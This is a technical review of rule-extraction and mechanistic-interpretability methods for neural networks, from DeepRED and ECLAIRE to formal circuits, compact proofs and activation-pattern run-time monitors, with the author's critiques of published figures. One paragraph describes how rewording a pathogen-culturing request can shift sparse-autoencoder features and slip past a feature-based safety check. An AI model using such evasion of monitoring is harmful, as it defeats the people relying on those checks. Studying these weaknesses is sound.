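Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks since the 1990s, mainly in two ways. Black-box methods, often called pedagogical, run the network on a dataset and train a decision tree to reproduce its outputs. Layer-by-layer methods, called decompositional, learn rules over the hidden neurons and then rewrite those rules in terms of the inputs.

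DeepRED is a layer-by-layer method, and perhaps the first rule-extraction method for networks with many layers, according to the review *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016). It works backwards from the output:

1. Train a tree to predict the class from the last hidden layer. Each path through the tree gives a rule such as "if c > 0.2 and d ≤ 0.1, then class 1".
2. For each condition in the rule, train another tree to predict from the previous layer whether that condition holds.
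3. Replace each condition with the rules from its tree, and write out every combination.
4. Repeat until all the conditions are about inputs.

Step 3 multiplies the number of rules. If every rule has three conditions and every condition turns into five rules, one rule becomes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 rules after one layer, 15,625 after two and almost two million after three. REM-D, a later version, uses a better tree-learning program and merges rules as it goes. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) lists these changes as improvements in time and memory, but REM-D still multiplies out the combinations.

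Every tree also introduces some error, partly because it compares one input at a time with a threshold. In the small network with neurons a, b, c and d, "a on, b off" means exactly that x1 > x2 and x1 ≤ −x2. These boundaries are diagonal, so a tree can only approximate them with steps. A closer approximation needs more steps and therefore more rules.

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, a method that avoids the multiplication. ECLAIRE labels each training input by whether it satisfies a rule's whole precondition, then trains one tree to predict that label from the raw inputs. If the tree has five paths on which the precondition holds, the rule becomes five rules instead of 125. ECLAIRE does this for every hidden layer and pools the resulting rules, and those that apply to an input vote on its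 class.

The comparison of the methods used MAGIC, a dataset of simulated telescope readings. The network has to tell gamma rays from background particles using ten measurements.

| Method | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box tree | 85.4% | 58 | 3.6 | 3 s |
| DeepRED, with a newer tree learner | 81.0% | 5,143 | 5.4 | 708 s |
| REM-D | 81.1% | 3,617 | 5.4 | 356 s |
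| ECLAIRE | 87.4% | 396 | 3.8 | 58 s |

ECLAIRE outperforms the older layer-by-layer methods, but the black-box tree comes within two points of its fidelity with about a seventh as many rules. On a task with 26 letters, the black-box tree had higher fidelity than ECLAIRE, at 60% against 56%. DeepRED and REM-D scored about 4%, the same as guessing.

The hidden layers help most when no single input is informative. In one synthetic task, each example has ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the class depends on whether exactly one of the first two rounds to 1. Neither number predicts the class by itself, so a decision tree has no useful first split. The black-box tree found no rules and had 53% fidelity. ECLAIRE reached 91% because the network's neurons had already combined the two numbers. However, it used 87 rules, while four rules with two conditions each would describe the task perfectly.

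*CGXplain* (2023), by Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, combines the two approaches. It starts with a black-box set of rules and looks for hidden-layer rules that predict where this set disagrees with the network. It then rewrites the hidden-layer rules in terms of the inputs. Because this step still introduces errors, it keeps only the rewritten rules that improve the result.

### Choosing the neurons first and grounding them later

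The method in *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) first finds a rule over the neurons of one layer. Grounding is a separate step, in which users can choose how to ground each neuron.

To find the rule, the program gives every neuron a threshold t for each class and measures how well it separates that class from the others:

purity(t) = share of the class with a value of at least t + share of all other inputs with a value below t.

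A neuron that separates the class perfectly has a purity of 2, and a useless one has a purity of 1. In the small network, neuron a has the values 1, 1 and 2 on the three class 1 inputs from the earlier table, and 0 and 1 on the two class 2 inputs. With t = 1, its purity for class 1 is 3/3 + 1/2 = 1.5. Neuron c is at least 0.3 on every class 1 input and 0 on the others, so its purity at t = 0.3 is 2.

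For each class, the program keeps the neurons with the highest purity and records which of them reach their thresholds on each training input of that class. Every combination that occurs becomes a clause, a list of conditions that must all hold, and an input satisfies the rule if it satisfies any clause. This produces many long clauses, so a decision tree reduces them to a shorter set.

For tables of numbers, grounding means learning when each neuron condition holds as a function of the inputs. A tree can do this, but the method also allows formulas with weighted sums, which can express a diagonal boundary such as x1 − x2 > 0 exactly. By definition, the program learns each grounding only from inputs of the rule's own class, which looks like a mistake. In the small network, a ≥ 1 holds for all three class 1 inputs, so a tree could learn only that the condition always holds, and the rule "if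 a ≥ 1, then class 1" would become "always class 1".

Geng and colleagues report these results for MAGIC. I have added the last two columns.

| Method | Fidelity | Time | Clauses | Reported "average clause length" | Conditions per clause | Conditions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box tree | 85.4% | 2 s | 57.8 | 208.7 | 3.6 | 209 |
| ECLAIRE | 87.4% | 240 s | 392.2 | 1,513.4 | 3.9 | 1,513 |
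| CGXplain | 91.5% | 45 s | 7.4 | 11.6 | 1.6 | 12 |
| NeuroLogic | 90.8% | 17 s | 6.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 22 |

The reported clause lengths are not comparable. The figures for the black-box tree and ECLAIRE match the number of rules times the conditions per rule in ECLAIRE's own paper, so they are total numbers of conditions. The CGXplain figure is probably a total too. NeuroLogic's 3.6 can't be a total, because its six clauses must have at least six conditions between them. Counted the same way, NeuroLogic's rules for MAGIC are nearly twice as long as CGXplain's, although the NeuroLogic paper presents short clauses as one of the method's main advantages.

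The paper also doesn't say whether its clause lengths include the grounding. They probably don't, because it defines clauses as conditions on neurons. The conditions in the other three methods are already about telescope measurements. If a NeuroLogic clause has four neuron conditions and a tree with three paths grounds each one, writing the clause out over the inputs gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 clauses. The same multiplication made DeepRED's rules grow. The comparison shows that a few neurons in the last hidden layer nearly determine the output, but it doesn't show that people would find the grounded rules shorter.

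### A test on a language model

Because NeuroLogic needs only one layer at a time, it can run on much larger networks. Geng and colleagues tried it on DistilBERT, a six-layer language model with 66 million parameters. The version they used was trained to sort Twitter posts into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. They kept 15 neurons per class in each layer. The rules from the first layer classified 39% of the posts correctly, while those from the sixth layer classified 80.58% correctly, compared with 80.59% for the model itself.

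The near-identical accuracy doesn't show how often the rules and the network agree. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 19.4% of posts could disagree on up to 39% if their errors fall on different posts, and the paper doesn't give the fidelity for this test. A close match is also less impressive at the sixth layer, because it is the last before the output and its neurons should nearly determine the answer. Even so, the rules for that layer have 114 clauses, with between four and six neuron conditions each on average.

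To link the rules to words, the program hides one word of a post at a time. If hiding a word makes a true clause false, the program records the word and its rough position, such as at the end of a sentence or after the subject. For the main sadness clause in the first layer, the recorded words are mostly ones like "the", "i" and "of". In the sixth layer, they include "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare".

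Geng and colleagues then compared these words with EmoLex, a dictionary of words that people associate with emotions. For detecting sadness, NeuroLogic's words had an F1 score of 0.499 and EmoLex had 0.297, where F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. EmoLex is a weak comparison because it wasn't compiled for these posts or this model. A word list learned from the same posts, using the model's own labels, would be a fairer one. An F1 of about 0.5 also suggests that the neuron rules lose much of their accuracy when words replace neurons. Even if hiding "sad" switches a condition off, not every post containing the word necessarily switches it on.

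### From neurons to named features

Feature-guided analysis extracts rules that predict a feature of an image from neuron values, such as "if these neurons have values in these ranges, then a pedestrian is present". People first label whether each image has the feature. A program then trains a decision tree to predict the labels from the neuron values and keeps the pure leaf that covers the most images.

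Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) repeated this work on new data in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*. The original study's code wasn't public, so they adapted the code of Prophecy, the rule-mining tool. The table compares their averages on test images with the original study's. Recall is measured among the images that show the feature.

| Task | Study | Precision | Recall | Conditions per rule |
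|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2025 | 99.6% | 60.3% | 23.4 |
| Types of lymphoma | 2025 | 99.4% | 46.1% | 14.0 |
| Runway images | Original | 76.7% | 61.9% | 3.5 |
| Driving scenes | Original | 74.3% | 32.1% | 18.1 |

Formica and colleagues conclude that the method is more precise on their data than in the original study. But their features are much easier, because they are the network's own output classes or groups of them. For the digits, "line" means a 1, 4 or 7, and "circle" means a 0, 6, 8 or 9. Six of the ten rules for single digits begin with a condition on what appears to be the network's score for that digit. The team also removed misclassified images before training the trees, and the lymphoma labels came from a network of the same design as one they tested. The driving features, such as whether a vehicle is parked or a pedestrian is moving, are closer to what people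 would want in a requirement. For these features, the average rule is wrong about a quarter of the time and misses two-thirds of the cases.

Recall also depends heavily on the network. Across three digit networks, average recall was 60%, 76% and 82%, while precision stayed above 99%. Recall for "line" was 29% in one network and 90% in another. Retraining one lymphoma network on different parts of the data changed average recall by up to 23 percentage points. High recall for a feature in one network is therefore weak evidence of high recall in the next version.

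Joining several rules for the same feature can raise recall. In *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026), joining the ten widest rules raised average recall on the digits from 60% to 85%, while precision fell only from 99.7% to 98.8%. Each rule is a path through the same tree, and no image can follow two paths, so the recall of the joined rule is the sum of the separate recalls. But joining also makes the rule longer, and when the program added rules until they covered 95% of the training images with the feature, the average number of conditions rose from about 20 to 780.

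The joined rule has to be "if the first or the second precondition holds, then the feature is present". The paper also writes it as "the first rule is true or the second rule is true", which it wrongly calls equivalent. No image satisfies both preconditions, so at least one rule is always trivially true because its precondition is false, and the second form is true whatever the image shows.

### Abductive explanations over concepts

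An abductive explanation over input features might list hundreds of pixels. Canizales and colleagues replace the pixels with concepts such as "harbour" or "forest", which they represent with concept vectors from CLIP. They split the network into an encoder, which turns an image into a vector of hidden values, and a head, which turns that vector into a class.

A set of concepts S is sufficient for a given image's class if the head still outputs that class as long as the concepts in S are kept, no matter which others are erased. S is a concept-based abductive explanation if it is sufficient and no proper subset of it is. For one image of a ship, the single concept "harbour" was an explanation.

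Erasing a concept means changing the vector so that the concept's strength becomes zero while the other strengths stay the same. This is difficult because concept vectors overlap. Suppose "harbour" is the direction (1, 0), "sea" is (0.6, 0.8), and the image's vector is (2, 1). Both concepts then have a strength of 2, measured as a weighted sum. Setting the first number to zero gives (0, 1), which erases "harbour" but also cuts "sea" to 0.8. To keep "sea" at 2, the vector has to become (0, 2.5), and there may be no image that produces it.

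Canizales and colleagues introduce an erasure method that solves this problem for any number of concepts with the smallest possible change to the vector. They also test two existing methods. SPLiCE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few concepts and drops the unwanted one. LEACE transforms the vectors so that no linear classifier can detect the concept. They didn't use SPLiCE on VGG19 because its rewriting often changed the predicted class even when nothing was erased.

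With 300 concepts, there are far too many combinations to check, so the programs assume monotonicity: if the head outputs the original class for some combination of concepts, restoring another erased concept never changes the class. The program then needs only one check, in which it erases every concept outside S. If the head still outputs the original class, restoring any of the erased concepts won't change it.

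The assumption that restoring concepts won't change the class often fails. Suppose a network classifies an image as "ship" with only the concept "harbour" left, as "truck" once "wheels" is restored, and as "ship" again with every concept restored. "Harbour" would pass the single check, made with no other concepts present, but it wouldn't be sufficient. Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption by adding up to ten random concepts to explanations that had passed. The class stayed the same in 99% of the checks for lakes that a network had mistaken for pasture, but in only 53% for rivers it had mistaken for crops. They write that sufficiency is preserved in "the great majority" of cases, which overstates the result for rivers. They also prove that minimal contrastive explanations don't need the assumption.

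The programs found hundreds or thousands of explanations for each behaviour, such as "correctly classified cars". But for each of the four behaviours in the main results, five or fewer explanations were enough, with at least one erasure method, to cover all the images that kept their class when no concept was erased. Explanations with one or two concepts tended to cover more images than longer ones. Some common explanations were strange, including "fairy" and "coal" for satellite images of crops. These could mean that the network uses a bad cue or that the concept vectors are poor.

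The guarantee is much weaker than for input features:

| | Over input features | Over concepts |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The values of some features | Some concepts in one image's vector |
| What can change | The other features, to any permitted value | The other concepts, each kept or erased |
| What the program checks | Every such input | One vector, with all other concepts erased |
| What people have to trust | The verifier | The concept vectors, the erasure method and monotonicity |

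An explanation over pixels covers every image that matches the fixed pixels, even if hardly any real image does. An explanation over concepts covers only altered versions of one image's hidden values, so it proves nothing about another image of a ship in a harbour. Applying it to other images means relying on how often the same explanation appeared in the sample.

### Word rules for features in a language model

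Language models allow a more direct translation because their inputs are already words. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) look for rules describing which words activate sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model.

These features describe the output of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens. A head gives each token so far a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and takes a weighted sum of what the tokens contribute. Whether a feature switches on therefore depends on which tokens get attention and on whether they push the feature up or down. Friedman and colleagues calculate a score for each from the head's weights, and find three kinds of rule:

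- A skip-gram rule needs one word somewhere before another. One feature switches on at "then" if "If" came earlier.
- An absence rule needs a word to be missing. Another feature switches on at "com" after "://", as in a web address, but "twitter" suppresses it.
- A counting rule depends on how often a word appears. A third feature tends to be stronger when "games" occurs several times.

Absence rules arise because tokens compete for attention. Suppose "://" gets a weight of 0.8 and pushes the feature up by 1 per unit of weight, while the other tokens have no effect, so the total is 0.8. If "twitter" then appears and takes a weight of 0.5, "://" is left with 0.4. If "twitter" also pushes the feature down by 0.5 per unit, the total falls to 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. People who look only at texts that activate the feature strongly will probably miss this rule, because those texts don't contain "twitter".

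For each feature, the program ranks 10,000 pairs of earlier and current features and joins the best ones with "or". About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Later layers needed more rules and still gave worse results. The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to separate the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly from 100 random texts that didn't activate it at all, so there were few near misses. A set of rules that never predicted activation also scored 100% precision.

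The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of features with absence rules: over a quarter in the abstract, over a third in the introduction and a majority in the results. The effect itself is well supported, because adding the suppressing word to the start of a text lowered the feature's activation, and more copies lowered it further.

Only the first layer's rules translate directly into words. Rules in later layers refer to features of the layer below, which must themselves be translated. Tracing these features back through the layers makes the rules longer, as in DeepRED. The MLP layers in between have no rules of this kind, so a translation that omits them is incomplete.

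### What grounding does to a proof

Suppose a verifier has proved that a car brakes whenever neuron h is on, and people have found that h tracks pedestrians. They test this on 10,000 labelled images, 1,000 of which show a pedestrian:

| | Pedestrian | No pedestrian | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| h on | 950 | 50 | The car brakes |
| h off | 50 | 8,950 | Nothing |

The grounding is right 95% of the time in both directions, so 95% of the images where h is on show a pedestrian, and h is on in 95% of the images that show a pedestrian. But "if there is a pedestrian, the car brakes" is no longer a proved rule. The proof covers only the 950 of 1,000 pedestrians for which h is on, and the car may or may not brake for the other 50. We can only estimate that the car brakes for at least about 95% of pedestrians in images like these. The 50 missed pedestrians may mostly belong to one group, such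 as wheelchair users.

The precision of h as a sign of a pedestrian matters most for explaining why the car braked, but a safety requirement depends on its recall. Feature-guided analysis favours precision because it selects rules that make no mistakes on the training images. In the original driving study, the rule for "pedestrian present" had a precision of 70% and a recall of 35%. A proof that the car brakes whenever that rule's 25 neuron conditions hold would cover only about a third of the test images that contain a pedestrian.

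## Whether a rule describes how the network decides

Even if a verifier proves that a car brakes whenever neuron h is on, h may have nothing to do with the braking. For example, suppose the small network has an extra neuron e in its second layer, with the same incoming weights as c but outgoing weights of zero. Then e and c always have the same value, but e has no effect on the output. The table shows which of four easily confused properties hold for the rule "if e is on, then class 1".

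| Property | Test | Result for e |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Does "class 1 if e is on, otherwise class 2" match the network's output? | Yes, except where the classes tie |
| Proved sufficiency | Does every input that switches e on get class 1? | Yes |
| Correlation | Is e on for the class 1 inputs in a dataset and off for the others? | Yes |
| Part of the computation | Does changing e's value ever change the output? | No |

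Setting e to 0 or 100 changes neither score, but setting c to 0 for the input (1, −1) changes the result from class 1 to a tie. Although the rules about c and e are equally true and cover the same inputs, only the rule about c is faithful.

### The argument for hidden-layer rules

People often assume that hidden-layer rules are more faithful than input rules. The argument runs roughly like this:

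1. The input can affect the output only through the values in each hidden layer.
2. The layers near the output hold the features that the network uses to decide.
3. A short condition on those features that predicts the output therefore captures the reason for it.

Gopinath and colleagues give a version of this argument for Prophecy, their rule-mining tool. They write that layers closer to the output typically contain the logic behind a model's decisions, so simple rules over those layers can capture it.

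The first premise is true of a simple feed-forward network, but it concerns a whole layer, and a rule lists only some of the layer's neurons. The second premise is plausible, but the closer a layer is to the output, the more likely a rule is to restate the network's answer, as the digit 5 rule probably does.

The conclusion doesn't follow from either premise. A decision tree picks the neurons that best predict the output, but c and e look identical in its training data, so only chance determines whether it picks the neuron that the network uses.

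Trained networks contain information that later layers ignore. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer that counts up to ten black shapes with 100% accuracy. The model keeps a vector, called a token, for each image patch, plus a summary token that provides the final answer. At each layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the count from a single token. They also copied tokens from a run on one image into a run on another to see whether the answer changed.

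In the final layers, the probe predicted the count from a shape's token with over 90% accuracy, but copying that token had no effect on the answer. A rule mined from these tokens could therefore predict the count very well without describing anything the network uses. Copying had no effect partly because the shapes' tokens have no route to the output after the last attention step. But copying the summary token in the middle layers also made no difference, even though the probe was over 90% accurate there.

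In the middle layers, the probe predicted the count poorly from the shapes' tokens, but copying one of those tokens could change the answer from 1 to 2, even when the same shape was already present in both images. A search for neurons that predict the count would probably miss these tokens.

Rules over directions in activation space have the same problem. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the sparse autoencoder features that a probe relies on with those that a model's output is sensitive to. Removing features that were in both groups changed the output much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that probes could read many task variables from a model that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Removing the directions the probes found had little effect, or about as much effect as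 removing random directions.

### Mined rules that fail on new images

Some mined rules do not even predict the output on new data. The CLIP rules that Gopinath and colleagues mined from 263,168 activations per image had 100% precision in training but did little or no better than chance on test images. The reported percentages imply these counts for the 149 test images, out of 497 images in total:

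| Rule predicts that CLIP is | Precision | Base rate | Applies to images CLIP got right | Applies to images CLIP got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67% (69 of 103) | 67% | 69 of 100 | 34 of 49 |
| Wrong | 36% (4 of 11) | 33% | 7 of 100 | 4 of 49 |

The first rule applies to 69% of the images that CLIP got right and 69% of those it got wrong, so knowing that the rule applies to an image doesn't help predict whether CLIP got it right.

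The second rule would do much worse in ordinary use. CLIP classified 98% of the full set of 5,173 images correctly, but the team kept all the images it misclassified and only 400 of those it got right. If the rule flagged the same shares of correctly and incorrectly classified images in the full set, only about 2% of the images it flagged would be mistakes.

The team also mined separate rules for cars and trucks. On test images, the rules for correctly classified cars and correctly classified trucks each had a precision of 59%, against a base rate of 34%. Both rules start with a threshold on neuron 396, which seems to separate cars from trucks, so they may beat the base rate just by identifying the vehicle. A rule that picked out all the cars would have had a precision of 70% for correctly classified cars, because CLIP was right about 50 of the 71 test cars.

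Even a better rule for predicting whether CLIP's answer is correct could not describe a step in CLIP's computation, because correctness depends on the image's true label, which the network never receives. At best, such a rule could detect signs that an image is difficult.

### Input rules that leave out the mechanism

A proved input rule is exactly true of the network, but it doesn't say how the network gets from the input to the output. Here are two ways to compute the larger of two numbers:

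- max(0, x1 − x2) + x2
- half of (x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1)

For the input (3, 2), the first network adds the difference, 1, to 2, and the second takes half of 5 + 1 + 0. Both give 3. Every input rule that is true of one network is also true of the other, including "if x1 > x2, then the output is x1". Input rules only relate inputs to outputs, so no collection of them could reveal which method a network uses.

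These rules can still show which inputs matter. If the ACAS Xu rule holds "whatever the speeds", changing the speeds never changes the advisory in that encounter. This is a causal claim about the inputs, and the verifier has checked it for every permitted change.

### Changing activations

Researchers can test whether a neuron is part of the computation with an intervention, in which they change the neuron's value and observe the output. Examples include copying a token between runs and the concept erasure that Canizales and colleagues used.

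An intervention can put the network in a state that no permitted input produces. Suppose both inputs to the small network lie between 0 and 1. The input (1, 1) gives a = 0 and b = 2, and the network picks class 2. The input (0.7, 0) gives a = 0.7. If we copy this value of a into the run on (1, 1), then c and d are both off and the classes tie. This shows that the later layers respond to a, but a + b is now 2.7, and it never exceeds 2 for permitted inputs.

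Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the values of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. One input can put them r to the right of the centre, and another can put them r above it. Combining the first neuron's value from the first input with the second neuron's value from the second input gives a point about 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. The same thing eventually happens with almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. In experiments with three common kinds of intervention, the changed activations differed measurably from natural ones.

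Some of these changes, such as any change to e, are harmless because later layers don't use the difference, so the output is the same as in a natural state. The harmful changes activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. Suppose the small network also has a neuron g = max(0, a + b − 2), which adds its value to the score for class 1. No permitted input activates g, but in the run with a = 0.7 and b = 2, g is 0.7 and the network outputs class 1. A researcher who expected a to produce class 1 would take this as confirmation, although the result comes entirely from g, which does not affect the network's normal decisions.

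Grant and colleagues stress that unnatural activations do not by themselves make a conclusion wrong. As a partial remedy, they add a penalty that keeps the changed activations closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the difference between changed and natural activations without making the interventions less accurate.

### Circuits with proofs

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that is supposed to produce some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing all the other parts at zero or at their average values, then comparing its outputs with the network's on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with proofs of two properties:

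- **Input robustness.** The other parts stay at constant values, which were zero in the experiments. For every input in a ball around a reference input, the circuit's output is within δ of the network's.
- **Patching robustness.** The circuit receives a fixed reference input. The other parts can take any combination of values that some input in a chosen region gives them, and the output still stays within δ of the network's.

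To prove input robustness, the program joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, and the verifier α,β-CROWN bounds the difference between their outputs. The search for a circuit applies the deletion method from abductive explanations to the network's parts, which are neurons for the digit network and convolutional filters for the others.

The table compares this search with a version that uses sampled inputs. A circuit counts as robust if the guarantee holds for the whole ball.

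| Images | Parts kept, sampling | Robust circuits, sampling | Parts kept, proof | Time per circuit, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runways | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second per circuit. The proved circuits are all robust by construction, so the more informative results are that so few of the sampled circuits were robust and that robust ones needed only a few more parts. The results for patching were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or average values were robust. The proved circuits were about the same size and took 3 to 90 minutes each.

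These proofs establish that a circuit can reproduce the output, which is weaker than showing that the network relies on it. An example from Hadad and colleagues makes this clear. A network has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and six parts:

- v1 equals x2.
- v2 and v3 both equal x1.
- v4 and v5 both equal "x1 XOR x2", which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.
- v6 is always 0.

The network combines all six with XOR. Equal values cancel out, so the output is always x2. The circuit containing only v1 gives the right output for every input, and so does the circuit containing v2 and v4. The two circuits share no parts, and the proofs give no reason to prefer one over the other as the network's mechanism.

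The example also shows that a "minimal" circuit can be larger than necessary. Removing any single part from the circuit with v1, v2 and v3 breaks the agreement, although v1 alone would be enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids such circuits if, among other conditions, any two partial states that the network can reach also combine into a reachable state. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition, because the values in each layer depend on those in the layer before.

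Input robustness may describe a state that the network never enters, because the other parts are all at zero. Patching robustness mixes values from two different inputs, and many of these mixtures are also unreachable. But this guarantee covers the network's natural states too, so the unreachable mixtures can only make it harder to prove, and the search may keep parts that the natural states don't require.

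### Features that change under paraphrase

A rule over sparse autoencoder features may not describe how the original network decides, because the autoencoder only approximates that network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which a request's strongest features indicate that it is about culturing a pathogen, but after a slight rewording they indicate that it is about workplace culture. A safety check based on the strongest features would then let the reworded request through.

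They measured this effect for nine combinations of a language model with a sparse autoencoder or a similar network. When a synonym replaced one word, the overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after averaged between 0.37 and 0.79 across layers, or roughly 11 to 18 shared features. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about 5 to 14 features were shared.

The features might change because the autoencoder is a poor approximation or because the model itself responds differently. To separate these explanations, Ladner and Althoff use a verifier to bound the largest difference between the autoencoder's output and the activations it should reproduce. The bound covers a whole region around the activations that the paraphrases produce. For GPT-2, the error grew in later layers. Training the layer 6 autoencoder using the verifier's bounds reduced the proven error bound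 by about 90%.

Even then, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would survive a paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2, which changes its prediction of the next token for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. That may be part of the reason, but two or three is only a proved minimum, and the real number could be much higher.

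### Understanding measured by the length of a proof

If people understand how a network works, they should be able to prove things about it with less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues use this idea to test explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works.

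The explanation is that the model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to. The more a proof relies on this explanation, the fewer cases it has to check. Where the explanation leaves something unspecified, the proof assumes the worst case.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
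| Treat the model's attention and copying steps separately | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Use the full explanation, but with cruder error bounds | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. The third is 16 times shorter again, but its bound is much looser because the explanation is only approximately right. The last two rows show that the bound can also tighten with about the same amount of computation. Some parts of the model hardly vary with certain inputs, so the tighter version replaces them with their average and bounds only the small remainder.

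Gross and colleagues also found that, for proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely, so the bound is a rough measure of faithfulness. The main obstacle is that small errors compound. When the team approximated several matrices separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the bound was useless even though the actual error was small.

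Compact proofs can expose a false explanation that interventions seem to support. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two permutations of five objects. Earlier work had explained such networks using sets of permutations called cosets, and had supported this explanation with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it. When they turned the explanation into a proof, it could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any network.

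Wu and colleagues' own explanation led to proofs that took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The average guaranteed accuracy was only 50.4%, because the lower bound was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Many of the networks with poor bounds turned out to work differently from the explanation. For the 55% of networks without a known mismatch, the average was 91.7%. A loose bound is still weak evidence against an explanation, they note, because the proof may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

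The models that Gross and colleagues studied had no MLP layers, which contain most of the neurons in a typical transformer. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues extended the approach to one MLP layer in a model that adds two numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 59. They found that the neurons together approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. This let them bound the layer's error without running it on every pair of numbers.

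In all three studies, people had to work out the explanation and write the proof strategy by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a program could build such a proof from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features for many layers. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method gives meaningful bounds within a single MLP layer, but the errors are still too large to guarantee anything about the whole model.

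## Checking rules while the network runs

Nobody can prove most hidden-layer rules for large networks, but a program called a run-time monitor can still check a rule's precondition on each input as it arrives. Unlike a verifier, the monitor handles only one input at a time. The network already computes the neuron values for that input, so the monitor only has to compare some of them with stored limits.

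Passing the check shows only that the input meets the rule's precondition. If a verifier has proved the rule, the proof guarantees that the output will satisfy the rule. If the rule held for 95% of test inputs, it will probably hold for this one too, as long as the input resembles them. If the input fails the check, the rule doesn't apply, and the output may be right or wrong.

Checking a rule while the network runs is more useful when nobody can observe the postcondition at the time, as with "the answer is correct", than when the output shows it, as with "the network picks class 1". A check can also let a program stop before the last layer or trigger an action such as a refusal.

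### Checks on inputs and on activations

Checks on inputs work well when the inputs have a physical meaning. Gopinath and colleagues proved that one ACAS Xu network outputs "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is between 55,948 and 679,848 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is between 1,145 and 1,200, and the intruder's speed is at most 60. A program can compare the readings with these limits first and skip running the network if they are all within range. If they aren't, an engineer can see at once which reading is out of range.

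Range checks are much less useful for images. A photograph of a shoe can have pixel values in the same range as a handwritten digit, so a range check would pass it to a digit classifier, which has to output some digit. A check on activations is more likely to catch the shoe, because the shoe may produce neuron values that no digit produced in training. But the alarm only shows that some neuron values were unusual, and people still have to work out what is odd about the image.

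Some proofs also depend on activation checks, because the proofs cover only the ranges of neuron values recorded in training. Examples are the steering proof for the Audi network and many of Prophecy's proofs.

### Storing the patterns seen in training

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, build a monitor from the on/off patterns of neurons in one layer near the output. For each class, the monitor stores the pattern of every training image that the network correctly assigned to that class. When the network later assigns a new image to a class, the monitor raises an alarm if the image's pattern isn't among those stored for that class.

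This can produce many alarms, so the monitor can also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in a few neurons. If the stored pattern is 001 and one neuron may differ, the monitor also accepts 101, 011 and 000. The table gives results for a layer of 40 neurons in a digit classifier that gets 1.19% of images wrong. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Neurons that may differ | Images flagged | Share of alarms that are real mistakes | Share of mistakes caught | Share of correct answers flagged |
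|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% | 0.4% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise the last setting, in which the monitor raises no alarm for 99.4% of images and almost a third of its alarms are justified. But the monitor then misses 84% of the network's mistakes. The first setting may be better for a system that can hand doubtful cases to a person.

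A second monitor, for stop signs, had a better trade-off, though it was tested on very few images (apparently 240, judging from the published percentages). Allowing three neurons to differ instead of none cut the number of alarms from 79 to 11, while the number that caught real mistakes fell only from 8 to 6.

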